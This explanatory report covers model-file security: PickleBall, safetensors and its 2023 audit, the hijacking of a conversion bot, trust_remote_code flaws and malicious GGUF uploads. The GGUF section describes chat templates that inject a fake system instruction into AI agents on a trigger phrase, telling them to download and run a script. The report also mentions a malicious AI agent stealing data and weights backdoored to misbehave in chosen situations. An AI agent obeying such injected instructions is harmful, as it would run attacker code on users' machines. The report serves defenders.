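In tests by Kellas and colleagues, PickleBall and weights-only mode both blocked all 84 malicious models. PickleBall failed to load 51 of the 252 harmless models (20.2%), compared with 95 (37.7%) for weights-only mode. Both rates may be higher than most users would see, because the researchers chose libraries that define their own model classes. YOLO models accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, which the researchers attributed to inconsistent class names in those files.

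PickleBall takes more preparation than weights-only mode. The user has to know which library a model needs, and the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before their analysis worked properly. PickleBall's lists also leave some functions available that an attacker might be able to combine to do harm. The researchers knew of no such attack but could not rule one out.

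## How safetensors removes code from the weights file, and what it leaves exposed

Weights-only mode and PickleBall limit what a pickle can do while it loads. Hugging Face's safetensors format, released in September 2022, avoids unpickling altogether. The format cannot store a model's architecture or custom Python objects, so a program has to get those elsewhere.

### What is in the file

The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of the header as a whole number. The header comes next, as JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, and the positions where its data starts and ends. It can also include short notes, such as which library the weights are for. The rest of the file is the raw numbers.

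The library's main source file, safetensors' *tensor.rs*, includes a complete example that is only 84 bytes long.

| Part | Contents | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Header length | The number 60 | 8 |
| Header | One tensor named "test", made of 32-bit whole numbers in two rows and two columns, from position 0 to position 16 | 60 |
| Data | Four zeros, each taking four bytes | 16 |

Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* has a larger example, gpt2, the small OpenAI model that Wiz copied for its attack. Its header lists a tensor named `h.10.ln_1.weight`. The tensor's type is F32, a 32-bit floating-point number that takes four bytes, and its shape is [768], a single row of 768 numbers, so it needs 768 × 4 = 3,072 bytes. The header places it between positions 223154176 and 223157248, counting from the start of the data. Those positions are also 3,072 bytes apart, so the entry is consistent.

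A program can fetch the first eight bytes and then the header to learn what a file contains without downloading the weights. The Hub uses this to display information about models. For gpt2, the header lists tensors containing a total of 137,022,720 numbers, all of type F32.

### Why the file cannot run code

A safetensors file contains no instructions, so for every file the loader reads the header, checks it and returns the requested parts of the data as tensors. Each tensor's number type must come from a fixed list, and its shape and positions must be whole numbers. Names and notes can contain any text, but the loader never uses that text to look up a function, so naming a tensor `exec` doesn't make the loader run anything.

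A malformed file could still crash or mislead a program, so the loader checks several things before it returns any tensors. It rejects headers longer than 100,000,000 bytes, which stops an attacker from tying up a computer with enormous JSON. It then sorts the tensors by position and checks that the first starts at zero and each later one starts exactly where the previous one ends. This rules out gaps, which could hide other data, and overlaps, which could make a small file expand into a much larger model in memory.

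The loader also repeats the gpt2 calculation for every tensor, comparing the space its type and shape require with the space between its start and end positions. It rejects a shape so large that the multiplication would overflow, because the result could wrap around to a small, plausible number. The last tensor must also end where the file ends. In the 84-byte example, the 8-byte length field, 60-byte header and 16 bytes of data add up to 84.

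### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face added some of these checks after an audit by Trail of Bits, the company behind Fickling. Hugging Face and two other AI organisations had commissioned the audit before making safetensors their default format. Two consultants reviewed the library from 20 to 24 March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, none rated high severity. Three were rated medium, three low and three informational, and the reviewers could not determine the severity of the other.

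One medium-severity finding was that the loader checked that the tensors followed one another, but not that the last one reached the end of the file. Anyone could therefore append other data and the file would still be valid. The auditors used this to build polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once. An attacker could combine a safetensors model with a different model in Keras's format, and two programs might then load different models from the same file. The auditors' PDF report is itself a polyglot, since it is also a ZIP archive containing four examples.

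Hugging Face fixed this by making the loader reject any file with leftover data. By 26 April, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. The tenth, an informational finding, concerned empty tensors. Hugging Face had started rejecting them but had to reverse the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce models that contain them.

Some of the nine fixes changed only documentation. For example, Hugging Face's library rejected headers that listed the same tensor name twice, but some other JSON readers keep the first entry and some keep the last, so two programs could load different weights from the same file. Hugging Face responded by improving its description of the format. The auditors also recommended replacing JSON and starting each file with a marker for its type and version. The current safetensors code still uses JSON and starts the file with the header length.

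The auditors, Dahlgren and colleagues, described the results more cautiously than the sponsors did. They wrote that they had "uncovered significant flaws" and rated the library's arithmetic, data handling and documentation as weak. But they rated its memory safety as strong and called the format "safer" than the alternatives. The three sponsors announced the results in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, published by one of them, EleutherAI.

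Both descriptions are defensible if "safe" means that loading a safetensors file won't run an attacker's code. The flaws in the loader could crash a program or make it behave incorrectly, but the auditors found no way to run code through them. EleutherAI acknowledged that nobody can prove there are no flaws. But it wrote in its summary that the audit found no critical flaw leading to code execution, and didn't mention a finding of undetermined severity about code execution in the tool that converts pickles to safetensors.

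### Converting a pickle means loading it

A program that converts a pickle to safetensors must first extract the tensors, usually by loading the pickle. If the pickle is malicious, its code can run during the conversion. Dahlgren and colleagues found that Hugging Face's conversion script used `torch.load` without weights-only mode. They could not rate the severity because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step, and the auditors marked the finding as resolved.

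Hugging Face offered the script as a public service on the Hub. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository, including someone else's. The service converted the PyTorch file, and a bot account called SFconvertbot opened a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or reject.

In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that this service still loaded pickles without restrictions. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* reports that the warning appeared only when someone ran the script from the command line. The researchers got their code to run on the service by submitting a malicious model. The bot's credentials were in the same environment, so an attacker could have stolen them and, posing as the bot, proposed changes to any repository.

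The researchers also built an imitation of the service and found that their changes to it persisted between requests. On the real service, an attacker might have used this to tamper with every model converted afterwards. HiddenLayer demonstrated the break-in on the real service but did not try to tamper with models or take the credentials, so it only inferred that these further steps were possible.

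Such an attack could have produced valid safetensors files with altered weights, which a pickle scanner would not have flagged. Owners had reason to trust the bot because it belonged to Hugging Face and offered a security improvement. It had made 42,657 contributions by then, and both Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. One was to a Google image model with 3.8 million downloads in the previous month. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model.

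HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing. Hugging Face's response is less clear. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* found a spike of 131 conversions on 27 March 2024. The paper suggests that Hugging Face may have just released a safer version of the tool, but it gives no direct evidence.

In December 2025, Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) described a similar problem in another conversion function, in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which could run text from a malicious checkpoint as Python code. Weights-only mode may not stop an attack like this, because the text is harmless until the conversion function runs it. It is therefore safer to convert an unfamiliar model both in weights-only mode and in an isolated environment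 that holds no credentials.

### Adoption

The *Empirical Study*, from January 2025, looked at how older models moved to safetensors. The researchers selected 1,032 repositories that predated the format and whose owners were still updating them in 2024. They found 418 changes that added safetensors files, and 95.7% of these came from owners accepting the conversion tool's pull requests rather than converting the models themselves.

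Most owners ignored the tool's pull requests. Across 35,094 repositories, 83.5% were still open and 13.9% had led to a change. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Hugging Face's own staff accepted 93%.

Some owners hesitated to convert their models for practical reasons. In the discussions the researchers read, developers wanted to check that the converted model still worked, and a few reported files that wouldn't load or models that performed worse. One possible cause is that some models use the same tensor in several places, which safetensors handles differently from PyTorch. Others cared more about speed than security. One developer wrote that the main benefit was faster loading, and EleutherAI had advertised loading about 100 times faster on an ordinary processor.

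Of the repositories that added safetensors, 98.7% also kept their old PyTorch files. Transformers loads the safetensors version when it can, but a program that loads the old file is still loading a pickle. Deleting the old files would protect more users but could break older software.

These figures probably understate how common safetensors is among newer models, because every repository in the sample was older than the format. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in only 9.3% of the popular newer repositories they examined.

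In April 2026 Hugging Face contributed safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts PyTorch. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), the maintainers called the move a step towards "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default". The move also gave the format a host outside Hugging Face five months before Nvidia agreed to buy the company.

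### Code beside the weights

A safetensors file does not describe how a model's layers fit together. Transformers has built-in code for common architectures and uses a configuration file to choose among them. For an unusual architecture, the repository can supply its own Python files, which Transformers runs only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. Turning it on lets the uploader run code on the user's machine, much as a malicious pickle would.

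The AI agent that JFrog caught in November 2026 used this route. According to ThreatRoundup, its fake Llama model had a configuration file that pointed Transformers to malicious Python files. With the setting on, those files would run before Transformers read any weights. The repository also contained two pickles with the same code, which weights-only mode would have blocked.

Five hours later, the same account published a model with no weights. A pickle scanner had nothing to inspect, and this was the model the Hub did not flag. Both models sent stolen data to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face, so blocking only unfamiliar websites would not have stopped the theft. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from the Hub but not write to it.

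Researchers have found ways to carry out such attacks even with `trust_remote_code` off. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw in how Transformers handled a model's configuration file. Transformers copied every field in the file into its own settings, including some meant only for internal use. One of these could name a repository of specialised code for graphics processors, which Transformers would download and run without asking. The model itself still loaded normally.

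The flaw affected versions from 4.56.0, released in August 2025, until Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0 in March 2026. People downloaded the affected versions about 232 million times in that period. But the attack needed an optional package, `kernels`, which had only about 1.7 million downloads, so the flaw put far fewer machines at risk than the first number suggests. Pluto Security argues that those machines were especially valuable targets, because the package is common on servers with graphics processors and access to company systems.

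OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* recommends version 5.3.0 or later. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

In June, OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) reported another flaw, in which a configuration file could override `trust_remote_code` when Transformers 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. In July, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three more in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

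None of these attacks needed a pickle, so converting the weights to safetensors would not have stopped them. They are closer to the Keras and Skops problems that Digregorio and colleagues described. Two of Hugging Face's main libraries had five flaws in one year, which is a good reason to keep those libraries up to date and to isolate models from unfamiliar uploaders even with the setting off.

### Programs hidden in GGUF files

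GGUF also stores weights as data, but its loaders are less strict about extra data at the end of the file. Programs such as llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, read only the parts listed in the header, so an attacker can append a whole program after the last tensor without affecting how the model loads.

Düzgün found two models like this among the five malicious ones in his November 2026 scan of the Hub. An account called Mir2k had hidden a Windows remote access trojan at the end of each. Nothing in a GGUF loader would run the trojan, so the uploader relied on the user to start it.

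GGUF files usually include a chat template, a small script that combines the user's messages into the text the model reads. On 26 November, a few days after uploading the models, Mir2k changed both templates. The new versions added an instruction for the model to start every answer with a command that would unpack the trojan if the user copied and ran it. The other three models, from a different uploader, targeted AI agents that can run commands. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script.

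The five models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total, possibly by fewer users. Hugging Face disabled all five after the scan, but *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another service for sharing models.

Since the 2023 audit, the safetensors loader has rejected files with extra data at the end, so it would have blocked Mir2k's hiding place. It would not have blocked the templates, which models in safetensors format also have, in a separate file. The trojan could also have been hidden in the weights themselves. Düzgün cites research from 2021 that hid malware there by changing the least significant part of each number. A safetensors loader would accept such a file, although another program would still have to extract the malware and run it.

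Users can guard against later changes like Mir2k's by pinning a model, which means always downloading one specific version. This helps only if that version is harmless.

### Safe files and harmful weights

The safetensors loader checks how many numbers a tensor contains, but not whether they make a good model. It accepts infinities and the special value "not a number". Dahlgren and colleagues listed this as a finding, and Hugging Face resolved it by documenting the behaviour.

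An attacker can also change the weights so that a model works normally except in chosen situations. HiddenLayer gives the example of a model altered to let someone past a facial recognition system. No code runs on loading, so weights-only mode and pickle scanners can't detect the change. Someone who compared the file with an earlier version would see that the numbers differ, but couldn't tell from them what the change does. An owner who receives a pull request with new weights therefore has little except the reputation of the sender's account by which to judge them.

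A cryptographic signature has the same limitation. It will still be valid if the weights were already harmful when the owner signed them, or if an attacker signed them with a stolen key. In HiddenLayer's scenario, an attacker who stole SFconvertbot's credentials could have sent a malicious pull request from Hugging Face's real account.
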